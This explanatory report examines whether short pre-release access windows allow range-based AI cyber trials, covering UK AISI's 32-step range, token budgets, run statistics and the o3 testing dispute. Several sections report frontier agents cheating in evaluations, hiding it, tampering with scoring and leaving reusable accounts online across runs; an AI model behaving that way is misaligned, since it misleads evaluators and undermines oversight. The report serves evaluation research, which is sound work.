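# Short pre-release access windows and the feasibility of range-based AI cyber trials

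## What a range trial is and what a pre-release window is

Companies that develop the most capable AI models often let government institutes test the models before release. Some of these tests check whether a model can break into computer systems on its own. The testers set the model up as an agent, meaning that software lets it issue commands, read the output and choose the next command. The time for testing is often short, and the test that most resembles a real intrusion is slow.

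A tester might receive a new model on a Monday, one week before its release. The test takes place on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps, from a first look around to control of the whole network. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built such a network, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. A week is a short time for such a trial. The model has to attempt the attack many times, because a single attempt may succeed or fail by luck. Before any attempt counts, somebody must connect the model to its tools and find the instructions under which it works best. Afterwards, somebody must read the logs, check the scores and write to the developer early enough for the developer to act on the result.

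### Capture-the-flag tasks and range trials

The quicker kind of test is the capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a short, self-contained exercise that security specialists also play competitively. The player connects to a vulnerable server and solves the task by finding a hidden string of characters, the flag. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute adopted these tasks early because it often had only a short window before a release and wanted tests that a computer could mark. Marking a CTF task only requires comparing two strings. Public CTF tasks also come with records of how long human players took. However, players post their solutions online, and these may end up in models' training data, so UK AISI also commissions its own tasks.

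CTF tasks leave out much of what an intruder does. Ghanem described the typical task as a handful of containers (isolated software environments that stand in for separate computers), nearly always running Linux, on a flat network where each can reach all the others. A quick scan shows the agent everything it can attack, and there are few false trails. Scoring is all or nothing, so an agent that gets most of the way receives the same score as one that gets nowhere, unless someone reviews the logs.

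A cyber range is a closed network of real or virtual machines that testers build as a target for attacks. A range trial is a set of runs in which an AI agent attempts a multi-step intrusion across several of the range's machines. A run is one attempt by one model at one task or range, from a clean start to success or cut-off.

Firewalls divide the range into segments, so an agent that has taken over one machine can see only what the firewalls allow from there. It has to explore the network (reconnaissance) and use what it learns in one segment in another. In Ghanem's example, a suspicious-looking PDF on one part of the network reveals the layout of other parts. Some discoveries turn out to be useless, and the agent then has to go back to something it passed over much earlier. The agent succeeds when it causes an effect that the testers can measure, such as data leaving the network or, in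 a range that imitates an industrial plant, a change in the machine controller's behaviour.

Much of this is tedious, which Ghanem thinks is why contest organisers leave it out. He also suspects that comparing humans and models on the tedious parts would teach the most. UK AISI points out that even expert-level CTF tasks test particular skills in isolation, while a real attacker chains dozens of steps together over hours, days or weeks. If a range has numbered steps, testers can also measure partial progress, such as an agent stopping at step 20 of 32, and see whether the next model gets further.

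The difference between CTF tasks and ranges is partly one of habit. Ghanem granted that one could add false trails, a monitoring system or a second operating system to a CTF task, but his institute mostly found it better to build from scratch. Ranges also differ from real companies. Ghanem said UK AISI's range trials assume that the attacker already has a foothold inside the network, so they do not test how the agent would get in. He also said evading detection was probably the first thing he would want to check, yet UK AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, still used ranges without active defenders or any penalty for setting off alarms. Success on those ranges is evidence about attacks on small, weakly defended networks that someone has already entered. It does not show that a model can hack a company, but it is much closer to showing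 that than finding a hidden string in a CTF task is.

### Why one trial needs many long runs

If a model completes a range in three runs out of ten on average, a tester who runs it once has a 70% chance of seeing it fail. The chance that every run fails is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, with three runs, and below 3% with ten. Ten runs are therefore usually enough to find out that the model can complete the range, but they give only a rough estimate of how often it does. Three successes in ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%.

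Testers usually cap each run with a token budget, which is the most text, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), that an agent may read and write. The cap keeps costs down and makes models comparable, but a low budget can hide an ability completely, because agents find some solutions only late in a run. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study by UK AISI with the security company Irregular, found that about 8% of the institute's tasks were solved only when testers raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. The institute gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, which could be enough to cross a threshold that matters for a risk decision. UK AISI also reports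 that the latest models scored even higher on its narrow cyber tasks with budgets of 100 million tokens and more.

A single run costs little. At the 50-million limit, UK AISI paid about $10 per run on average and less than $60 at most. It attributes the expense to the number of tasks and repeats. These also multiply the hours needed, which matters to a tester with a deadline. A bigger budget generally means a longer run, and ten long runs in sequence may not fit in a window where ten short ones would. Running them in parallel helps only if the tester has enough copies of the range and the developer's servers can keep up.

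Before the scored runs, testers carry out elicitation, the work on prompts, tools and software that brings out what a model can do. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the usual methods: rewording the instructions, adjusting settings such as the randomness of the output, giving the model extra training, getting past its safeguards, and building better software around it. Testers who do too little of this will underestimate the model. They can also overestimate it by tuning their set-up on the tasks they later use for scoring, so UK AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

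Elicitation takes time away from the trial. UK AISI writes its methods and a draft of the report before a model arrives. It can also plan the elicitation in advance, but testers can't choose the final prompts and settings until they have the model.

### The two institutes and what their findings can change

UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the British prime minister, according to AISI's *AI Security Institute* page. It tests leading models before and after release. It has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff, according to its *About* page.

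Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and by October 2026 it had a third name, which NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* page shortens to CAISSI. Its published assessments carry the name CAISI. According to the page, the center is responsible for unclassified evaluations of national security risks, including hacking. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put the center's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute gets, and reported that it had no permanent head and had stopped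 publishing its research. Without that research, it is harder for outsiders to establish how long the center has had access to each recent model.

Pre-release access depends on the companies' consent in both the US and Britain. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* describes developers' participation as voluntary, and The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes the British agreements the same way. A June 2026 US order on pre-release testing expressly creates no licensing requirement, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, which reports on a bill that would make reviews compulsory. A bad result therefore does not stop a release, though it gives the developer a reason to act while changes are still easy to make.

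The developer can strengthen the safeguards, for instance by closing a workaround the testers found, before anyone outside can exploit it. If the result is more worrying, the developer can limit the model to vetted users or delay the release. A finding that arrives a month after release can still lead to a patch or tighter access, but the developer cannot undo what people did with the model during that month. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, with which anyone can run a copy), it cannot recall the copies either. UK AISI also tests models after release, to monitor how they perform in actual use and to build baselines for judging the next one.

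### Which version the testers get

A model changes until shortly before its release, and sometimes afterwards. Developers save versions of it, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. If outside testers receive a checkpoint while training continues, their findings apply to the released version only as far as the two are alike. If a newer checkpoint replaces theirs halfway through a trial, the testers must either restart the runs or report on a version that won't be released.

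There is a case for deliberately accepting that uncertainty to gain more time for testing. In *Early lessons*, UK AISI considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which would be available earlier and similar enough to the release model. Earlier checkpoints are the obvious candidates. But the institute called the definition of "similar" an open scientific question, and a late round of training aimed at coding or long tasks could plausibly change the skills that a range trial measures.

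Versions of a model also differ in their safeguards. Developers train their released models to refuse harmful requests and often add filters on top. If a model refuses at the third step of an attack, the run ends, and testers learn something about the safeguards but nothing about the model's skill. NIST says that developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards for this reason. UK AISI asks for both a "helpful only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, and the version that the public will get, along with the means to switch safeguards on and off and to train the model further. Testers can use the first to estimate what an attacker who got past the safeguards could do, and the second to find out how hard it is to get past them. Both kinds of testing take time, and an institute without enough staff to do them in parallel has to divide its time between them.

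### Four quantities behind one number

The pre-release window is the time between an outside tester's first access to a model and the model's release. Reports about rushed or generous testing often give a single figure for this window, but the figure may refer to any of several lengths of time. Suppose a tester gets access on Monday the 1st and the model is released on Monday the 15th. The tester needs two days to connect the model and get the tools working, and two more at the end to check the results and write them up. That leaves four fewer days for running trials than the full two weeks.

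| Quantity | In the example |
|---|---|
| Date of first access | Monday the 1st |
| Days of active testing | Wednesday the 3rd to Monday the 8th |
| Date findings are due | Thursday the 11th |
| Release date | Monday the 15th |

The window is 14 calendar days, or ten working days. Active testing takes up six of those calendar days, or four working days. The developer could therefore describe the access as two weeks and a tester could describe it as four days, and both would be right.

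UK AISI's estimates in *Early lessons* show a similar gap between access and testing. It expected its lightest tier of tests, which are fully automated, to take a few days to run, but one to two weeks in total with quality checks and the report. It allowed one to two weeks for standard tests, which include some manual work, and several weeks for the most thorough ones. The institute described these tiers as an ideal it was still working towards, and it set them out before its published results included the 32-step range, so they are a better guide to the proportions than to the length of a range trial today.

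The deadline for findings matters more than the release date to anyone who wants the results to have an effect. If a report arrives on the eve of release, the developer can only postpone or go ahead anyway. In the example, the developer has two working days and a weekend to read the findings, repair a safeguard and test the repair. A later deadline would let the institute complete more runs but leave the developer less time to respond to the findings.

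Calendar days and working days measure different resources. Calendar days are the better measure for the runs themselves, because an agent can work through nights and weekends. Elicitation, repairing a broken range, reading logs and writing the report all need people, so only working days count for these tasks unless staff give up their weekends. The runs can lose weekends too, since the machines stand idle until Monday if the range crashes early on Saturday with nobody on duty. The unit also matters when comparing rules. Twenty working days are nearly as long as thirty calendar days, because they take up four weeks, and thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 working days if there are no holidays.

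## The Last Ones: how much time and computing one range trial needs

The Last Ones is UK AISI's range for a 32-step attack on a company network. The agent starts with a foothold inside the network and meets no defenders. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the whole attack.

The institute plots the average number of completed steps against the tokens used, which shows whether agents were still making progress when their budgets ran out. But if every run gets stuck at the same firewall, even ten runs give hardly any evidence about the steps behind it.

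Simultaneous runs each need their own copy of the range, because an agent that changes a password or crashes a server would disrupt the others. Each copy is a set of virtual machines. Ghanem explained in 2025 that the institute hosts them on powerful physical servers with a hypervisor, software that runs many virtual machines on one computer. It decided against containers because they make it hard to include operating systems other than Linux or realistic network monitoring. The number of copies therefore depends on how many servers the institute has. Each copy also has to return to a clean state before the next run.

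### The token budget of one run

UK AISI allows each run on The Last Ones up to 100 million tokens. Most of the tokens an agent uses are repeated input, because the software resends the task, the earlier commands and their output to the model each time it chooses a command. An agent with 100,000 tokens of history at each of 1,000 steps uses 100 million tokens but writes only a small part of them itself.

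No model completed the range on a budget of less than 30 million tokens, according to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*. A tester therefore can't save time by replacing one long run with several short ones on parallel copies. Three runs of 10 million tokens, for example, would each stop before the end.

The token budget has a more gradual effect on UK AISI's shorter tasks. In the joint test with Irregular, agents solved about 8% of tasks only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens. The test used part of the institute's private task collection and models released through November 2025. UK AISI gave the agents a compaction tool, which condenses the history of a long run to fit what the model can read at once. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. Many earlier agents had lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, so a longer run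 mostly just cost more. The institute cautions that its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate success rates precisely, and that it couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the software rather than the model.

Success on these tasks rises with the logarithm of the token budget, so the last few percentage points take the most tokens. One model goes from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. A tester who halves the budget from 50 to 25 million saves up to half the running time and loses about five points. On The Last Ones, the same cut would put the budget below the level at which any model has finished. The logarithmic rule describes an average over many tasks of different lengths, whereas a range is a single long task.

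Even 100 million tokens may be too few. The best model in UK AISI's comparison was still completing more steps as it approached the limit, so its score is a lower bound. UK AISI also had less data at high budgets than at low ones. Of the nine models it compared on The Last Ones, three had ten runs at the full budget, four had five, and the two oldest had none beyond 10 million tokens. For its long-term trend in shorter cyber tasks, UK AISI uses only 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the range budget. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the low cap keeps models comparable over time, and that without it the newest models succeed too often for UK AISI to calculate a trend.

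Real intrusions can take an expert much longer than 20 hours. UK AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow with the time the task would take a skilled human, according to a power law:

tokens needed = c × (human hours)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

Here c is a constant. An intrusion that would take a human 200 hours is ten times as long as The Last Ones, so it should need 10^0.7 to 10^1.0 (about 5 to 10) times as many tokens. No attempt completed the range with fewer than 30 million tokens, and the equivalent minimum for the longer intrusion would be 150 to 300 million. The budget of 100 million tokens would become 500 million to 1 billion.

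This extrapolation is weak. The institute fitted the curve to 78 of its own CTF tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. The longest task in the institute's suite takes a human 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and most of the human times are expert guesses. For each task, the fit uses the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve it. This reflects the luckiest or most efficient run, and a typical run would need more. The fit also leaves out tasks that no agent solved within its budget. If long tasks often need more tokens than testers allow, the true curve is steeper than the fitted one.

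UK AISI's round figures, millions of tokens for an hour-long task and billions for a week of work, seem to rise faster with task length than its exponent implies. Even going from 9 million to 1 billion tokens is a 111-fold increase, while a 40-hour week is only 40 times as long as an hour. The estimate could also be too high, because newer models solve some tasks with fewer tokens than their predecessors. The factor of 5 to 10 is enough to show that longer ranges will need much bigger budgets, but it is too uncertain for planning a trial.

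### How many runs are enough

An agent's results can vary a lot between runs of the same test. In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built eight ranges with 156 internal machines and had six AI agents each attack every range three times. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved an average of 31.7% of the tasks per attempt, and 43.9% in at least one of three attempts. On one range, the agent tried a ready-made exploit against a vulnerable message server and failed. In another attempt, it wrote its own exploit for the same server and took over the machine.

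On The Last Ones, UK AISI reported six completions in ten runs for a later version of Claude Mythos Preview, after three in ten for an earlier one. The Wilson interval is a standard way to work out which true success rates are compatible with so few runs. With p as the share of successes, n as the number of runs and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

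Three successes in ten runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 60% for the true success rate, slightly narrower than the 7% to 65% from a more cautious method. For six in ten, the interval is 31% to 83%. The intervals overlap between 31% and 60%, so the scores alone don't prove that the later version was better. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, their scores would still differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of comparisons. Extra runs narrow the interval slowly. With 12 successes in 40 runs, it is still 18% to 45%.

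A tester needs about 42 runs of each model to distinguish one that succeeds 30% of the time from one that succeeds 60% of the time. That number gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A smaller difference would require many more runs. If the tester already has 42 runs of the older model, only the new model has to be run during the pre-release window, provided that the range and the software around the agent have not changed.

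Detecting rare successes also takes many runs. If a model completes a range in 5% of its runs, the chance of seeing no success in n runs is 0.95^n. With ten runs, that chance is about 60%, and it takes 59 runs to bring it below 5%. An attacker can afford to repeat the attempt, so a 5% success rate still matters. If a run costs $20, twice what UK AISI paid on average for runs at half the token budget, the attacker would pay about $400 per success. AISI and Irregular recommend this measure, the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, for judging whether an attack is affordable.

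All of these calculations assume that the runs are independent. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 test on two other ranges, where agents had internet access and the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts online, and agents in later runs found and used them. When runs affect one another in this way, they provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs.

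### From runs to days

The duration of a range trial follows from a simple formula:

total time = set-up and debugging + (runs ÷ range copies, rounded up) × hours per run + review

If each of 20 runs lasts 12 hours, completing them on one copy of the range takes 240 hours, or ten days. Twenty copies reduce this to 12 hours. With five copies, there are four rounds, which take two days. A sixth copy saves no time, because 20 divided by 6 still rounds up to four, but a seventh reduces the number of rounds to three. In practice, some runs end early and free their copy for the next one, so this calculation slightly overstates the time.

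The 12 hours are a guess, and UK AISI's posts on Mythos Preview and on token budgets give no running times to replace it. Liu and colleagues do publish times for their own ranges. GPT-5.5 took 85 minutes per attempt on average, and the other five agents averaged between 81 and 111 minutes. However, the testers stopped every attempt after 500 steps or two hours, and averages this close to the time limit suggest that many attempts reached it. The averages therefore don't show how long the agents would have needed to finish.

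The agents' rate of token use is more helpful. Liu and colleagues list 37.36 for GPT-5.5 in a column headed "Cost (M)", which most likely means millions of tokens. An agent that uses 37 million tokens in 85 minutes uses about 7,300 a second, and would reach the 100 million allowed on The Last Ones in under four hours. The slowest of the six agents used about 2,700 a second, and would take more than ten hours. Twelve hours is therefore a cautious assumption for a run that uses all its tokens, if the developer's servers respond about as fast and UK AISI counts tokens the same way.

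Some runs last far longer. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced a timeline from UK AISI's report on the July test that shows a single run extending to 34.5 hours. That run took place on a different range, and the agent spent part of it trying to persuade strangers on the internet to accept its code, so some of the time may have been spent waiting for replies. Even so, a range run can last several times as long as a working day unless the testers set a time limit as well as a token budget.

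The table applies the formula to 20 runs at the three durations, leaving out set-up and review.

| Hours per run | One copy | Five copies | Twenty copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (GPT-5.5 under a two-hour limit) | 28 hours | 6 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 12 (assumed) | 10 days | 2 days | 12 hours |
| 34.5 (the long run of July 2026) | 29 days | 6 days | 1.4 days |

With enough copies, a month of runs can take a day and a half. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the commercial tester Irregular, states that the company typically runs at least thousands of simulations across several models before a release, and usually delivers within 48 to 72 hours. Most of these simulations are probably much shorter than a full attack on The Last Ones. If each lasted 12 hours, finishing 1,000 of them in 72 hours would require running 167 at a time.

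Twenty runs at the full budget use 2 billion tokens on the developer's servers. Spread over three days, this is about 7,700 tokens a second, roughly what a single GPT-5.5 agent used in the tests by Liu and colleagues. If all 20 runs happen at once and finish in 12 hours, the rate rises to about 46,000 a second. The servers don't have to process all of these tokens afresh, because they can store the part of the history that has not changed. But a developer may have set aside only a few machines for an unreleased model, and may be using them for its own tests in the same week.

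Server speed therefore sets a second lower limit on the running time, equal to the total number of tokens divided by the number the developer provides per second. At 2,300 tokens a second, 2 billion tokens take ten days, even if the institute has twenty copies of the range ready. An institute that has invested in copies needs to agree on a token rate with the developer before the window opens.

Set-up time is harder to calculate because it depends on what goes wrong. In some of UK AISI's runs in July 2026, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes another cyber test that was impossible to solve because of a configuration error. If testers discover such an error only when they read the results, they lose a whole round of runs. A short trial run can catch obvious faults, but a fault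 at step 25 goes unnoticed until an agent gets that far.

Liu and colleagues had to exclude 12 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused to continue, and they dropped runs that failed because a developer's service was unstable. Testers who need 20 usable runs should plan for a few more, or get a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

### Why somebody has to read the transcripts

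A computer can check whether the agent reached the end of a range, but not always whether it took the intended route. In July 2026, UK AISI published a study of cheating in its cyber tests. It defined cheating as any action outside a task's scope or against its rules that would give the agent a shortcut. Some agents searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked machines that weren't part of the task or probed the testing software for the answer. Every model in the study tried to cheat in some of its runs without being prompted to.

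Five of the models tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, with attempts in 67 of 475 runs. At these rates, a 20-run trial would have an 80% to 95% chance of including at least one attempt. The figures count attempts, most of which may have failed, and come from the institute's cyber tests in general, so the rate on The Last Ones could be different. Long runs give an agent more opportunities to cheat, and UK AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed cases.

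A single false success can change the conclusion of a ten-run trial. If one of three completions turns out to be a shortcut, the measured success rate drops from 30% to 20%. If the only completion is false, the testers have reported an ability the model hasn't shown. UK AISI reads transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them. It also reports that cheating seriously disrupted METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

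Asking a model whether it cheated can't replace reading the transcripts, because the models in the study didn't reliably admit to cheating when the institute asked them. They described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. In some cases, a model considered in writing whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

Evaluators could hardly read every message by hand within a short window. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, which summarises UK AISI's technical report on the July test, gives a total of 212,840 messages for 122 runs, or about 1,750 per run. Twenty such runs would contain around 35,000 messages, and reading them at five seconds each would take 48 hours, or six working days.

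UK AISI therefore screened those 122 runs automatically and had experts examine what the screening turned up. The review took hours and days during an urgent investigation, when staff presumably had few other priorities. AISI has also released two free tools, Inspect Scout and Transect, that help testers decide which parts of a transcript need a closer look. Irregular considers manual review necessary but insufficient. Ordinary security software is of limited help because the agent's task is to attack machines, so the software flags most of what the agent does. The serious incidents that Irregular investigated occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

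Testers can save time by reviewing the successful runs first, since cheating would distort the result most there. They still need to review the failed runs, because some may have failed when a virtual machine crashed or the model refused. Counting those as failed attacks would make the model look weaker than it is.

### Which stage takes longest

The slowest stage depends on the number of copies of the range. Suppose that set-up takes two days and review takes three, both guesses, and that the developer's servers can keep up. With one copy, the trial of 20 runs at 12 hours each takes 15 days, including ten for the runs. Five copies reduce the total to seven days and twenty reduce it to five and a half, so the last fifteen copies save only a day and a half. After that, the institute gains more from a faster review or a smoother set-up than from more servers.

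With a single copy, a transcript arrives every 12 hours, and staff can review it while the next run is under way. With twenty copies, all the transcripts arrive on the same day, so the remaining delay is in reading them. Early reading also lets staff correct a configuration error found in the first transcript before it spoils the other nineteen runs. It can therefore make sense to start with two or three runs and launch the rest only after someone has read those transcripts, even though this adds a round.

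Money is unlikely to hold up a trial of this size. At the $20 per run assumed above, 20 runs would cost about $400. Newer models may cost more per token, but the salaries of the people who prepare the range and read the transcripts would probably still exceed the token bill.

Extra copies of the range cannot shorten an individual run, because the agent has to see the result of one command before it chooses the next. This hardly matters when a run takes 12 hours. But a run of the 200-hour intrusion, using 5 to 10 times the tokens at the same speed, would take two and a half to five days. With the same two days of set-up and three of review, the trial would take seven and a half to ten days, even if all runs started at once on separate copies of the range.

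## OpenAI's o3 and the complaints about rushed testing

On 11 April 2025, five days before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Its eight sources, whom TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) describes as OpenAI staff and outside testers, attributed the change to competition from companies such as Google, Meta and xAI. Testing had taken six months for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

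### The complaints and OpenAI's replies

The main complaint was that testers had too little time. One current tester said OpenAI should be more cautious at this stage, not less, and called the new pace "reckless". Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* reports that, according to a person familiar with the GPT-4 tests, those tests revealed dangerous capabilities two months in. A one-week test might have missed them, although testers in 2022 presumably had fewer ready-made tests to start from.

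OpenAI replied that automated testing had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Automation saves much less time on a range trial than on short tasks, because the runs are long and people have to read the transcripts.

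Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the sources also said OpenAI was putting fewer resources into testing. In the clearest example, OpenAI had committed to specialised tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, but the Financial Times found that it had run them only on older, less capable models. Such tests can involve custom data, extra training of the model and outside experts. OpenAI answered that no common standard requires the extra training, and that it follows best practice and is open about its methods.

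Five days after the story, OpenAI published the system card for o3, the report that a developer issues with a new model. OpenAI mentions custom training in it, such as creating a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. That kind of training reveals knowledge the model already has, but not how much more dangerous the model could become if somebody trained it on biological data, so it addresses only part of the complaint.

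A former technical employee raised a different problem, calling it bad practice that OpenAI tested checkpoints and then released a later version. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Its system cards confirm that outsiders tested earlier versions; METR, for example, worked on earlier checkpoints of both GPT-4.5 and o3. For o3, OpenAI also offered outside testers the launch candidates and repeated its own automated tests on them. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists access to early checkpoints among the ways the company supports testers. This is reasonable, since waiting for the final version would have left them even less time.

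The eight insiders, the tester who said "reckless" and the former employee who criticised the use of checkpoints were all anonymous. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, spoke under his own name, but City AM quotes him only on the general rush and the lack of a law requiring companies to disclose what their models can do. The claim that testers had "just days" therefore rests on people whom outsiders cannot question, though in its reported replies OpenAI defends the faster schedule and does not deny it.

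### METR's access from o1-preview to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR's evaluations provide dates against which to check the story. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects published access times from system cards and evaluators' reports. It is a secondary source, which miclchen compiled with the help of an AI model and only spot-checked. It supplies the dates for o1-preview and GPT-5 in the table below, and METR's own figure for o3. The other testing times come from OpenAI's system cards and, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from METR.

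| Model | Release | From METR's first access to release | METR's testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 9 days | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | at least 7 days | 7 days |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | at least 15 days | 15 days or three weeks |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 28 days | three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 15 days | two weeks |

METR's testing time grew from six days to about three weeks in less than a year, and then fell to two weeks. METR wasn't among the testers who had less than a week with o3. It published its report on 16 April, so even 15 days of work must have begun by 2 April, nine days before the Financial Times story.

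This doesn't refute the story, because the table covers only one outside group and OpenAI's own staff also complained. Some testers may also have counted only their days with the launch candidate, in which case "just days" could be accurate even for a group that had worked on earlier checkpoints for weeks.

The six months for GPT-4 may cover the whole testing period rather than any one tester's access, so they are hard to compare with these figures. According to miclchen, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before the release but didn't state how long each had the model. For GPT-4o, outside testers had access to successive versions for about two and a half months before the launch in May 2024. Even so, Windows Central cites a report that OpenAI's safety team had little time to test the model, and that the company sent invitations to the launch party before the team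 ran its tests.

The differences between the rows determine whether a range trial would fit. The 20-run example for The Last Ones takes 15 days with one copy of the range and five and a half days with twenty. It would barely have fitted into the six days for o1-preview even with twenty copies, and a trial using a single copy would have fitted comfortably only into the three weeks for GPT-5.

### Why o3 has two testing times

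OpenAI wrote in the o3 system card that METR's work "spanned 15 days", while METR wrote that it did the work "over only three weeks". The simplest explanation is that OpenAI counted working days, since three weeks contain exactly 15, but the card doesn't specify working or calendar days. OpenAI may instead have counted calendar days of testing, while METR included time spent on analysis and writing.

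If the 15 days were calendar days, the one-copy range trial would have taken all 15, and a single crashed run could have made it late. Three full weeks would have left six days to spare.

### What METR could not establish

After testing o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, METR reported that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". Small changes to the agent software had raised the scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable, so the scores might have kept rising with more time. Such elicitation takes even longer on a range, because testers need new long runs to check each improvement.

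For GPT-4.5, METR ran what it called "quick experiments", using agent software optimised for o1. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) reports that the results fell between those of GPT-4o and o1, in line with internal test results that OpenAI had shared. Seeing those internal results made METR's findings more robust in a short time, but METR had to take OpenAI's results largely on trust. It described checking developers' internal results as a direction to explore further.

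Some of the limits on testing o3 had little to do with time. METR found that the model tried to game the scoring in about 1% of its attempts, and in one test it tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 experiments. METR saw no sign that o3 was deliberately hiding abilities, but said this wouldn't necessarily show up in the model's outputs. Detecting it reliably would probably require access to the model's internal reasoning, which extra days of testing cannot replace.

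### GPT-5 and the model that followed

METR's access window for GPT-5 was long compared with its others. METR received a first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. That gave METR 20 working days before release, and OpenAI six calendar days to act on the preliminary results.

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls the GPT-5 evaluation "a big step forward" in assessing the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over new models, and credits two advances in method. METR used automated review of GPT-5's reasoning to look for deliberate underperformance and cheating, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions that made METR more confident its measurements weren't misleading.

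Early findings can lead to changes before a model's release, as other testers' work on GPT-5 shows. Two outside groups spent two weeks testing it for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. They reported 47 findings, ten of them notable. OpenAI writes in the GPT-5 system card that it changed some safeguards before the release and planned further work on other risks.

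GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model that OpenAI released in November 2025, shows how quickly a two-week window can get used up. In its report on the model, METR gives a dated log:

- On 4 November, METR received an early checkpoint.
- On 7 November, it received another.
- On 11 November, it learned that the second checkpoint was to count as the final one.
- On 12 November, it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint, and that it should ideally repeat its tests.
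- On 14 November, it sent OpenAI a preliminary report.

METR collected its main results after the notice about the bug, so it had two days to do this before the preliminary report and a week before publication. Most of the earlier work served only as preparation or as a comparison.

METR still managed to screen 385 runs for cheating with an automated monitor. Staff checked the 27 runs it flagged and confirmed cheating in 14. Counting these as failures cut the estimate of the model's time horizon (the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time) from 3 hours 48 minutes to the published figure of about 2 hours 45 minutes.

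METR allowed up to 32 million tokens per attempt, although tokens beyond 5 million brought only modest gains. If the 385 runs averaged 5 million tokens each, they used about 1.9 billion in total, nearly as many as 20 full runs on The Last Ones. The true average could be well below 5 million, but if it was close, OpenAI's servers could have supported a range trial of that size within about a week.

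METR couldn't fully compare its own agent software with alternatives on the same tasks, which it attributed to its infrastructure rather than the deadline. It needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams before publishing. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information.

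### Mostly private testers, mostly shorter tasks

These records are only indirect evidence about government range trials. METR is a private nonprofit that takes no payment for evaluations, although companies give it access and tokens, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Its tests of OpenAI's models were mainly software and AI research tasks, with some cybersecurity tasks. Two other private groups, Apollo Research and SecureBio, tested for deception and biological risks.

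Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, ran the outside tests closest to a range trial. In its network attack challenges, o3 succeeded 29% of the time on average and GPT-5 49%. One challenge involved four machines, but the goal was still to find a hidden flag. GPT-5 had only 50 turns to find it, whereas an intruder on a large range may need hundreds.

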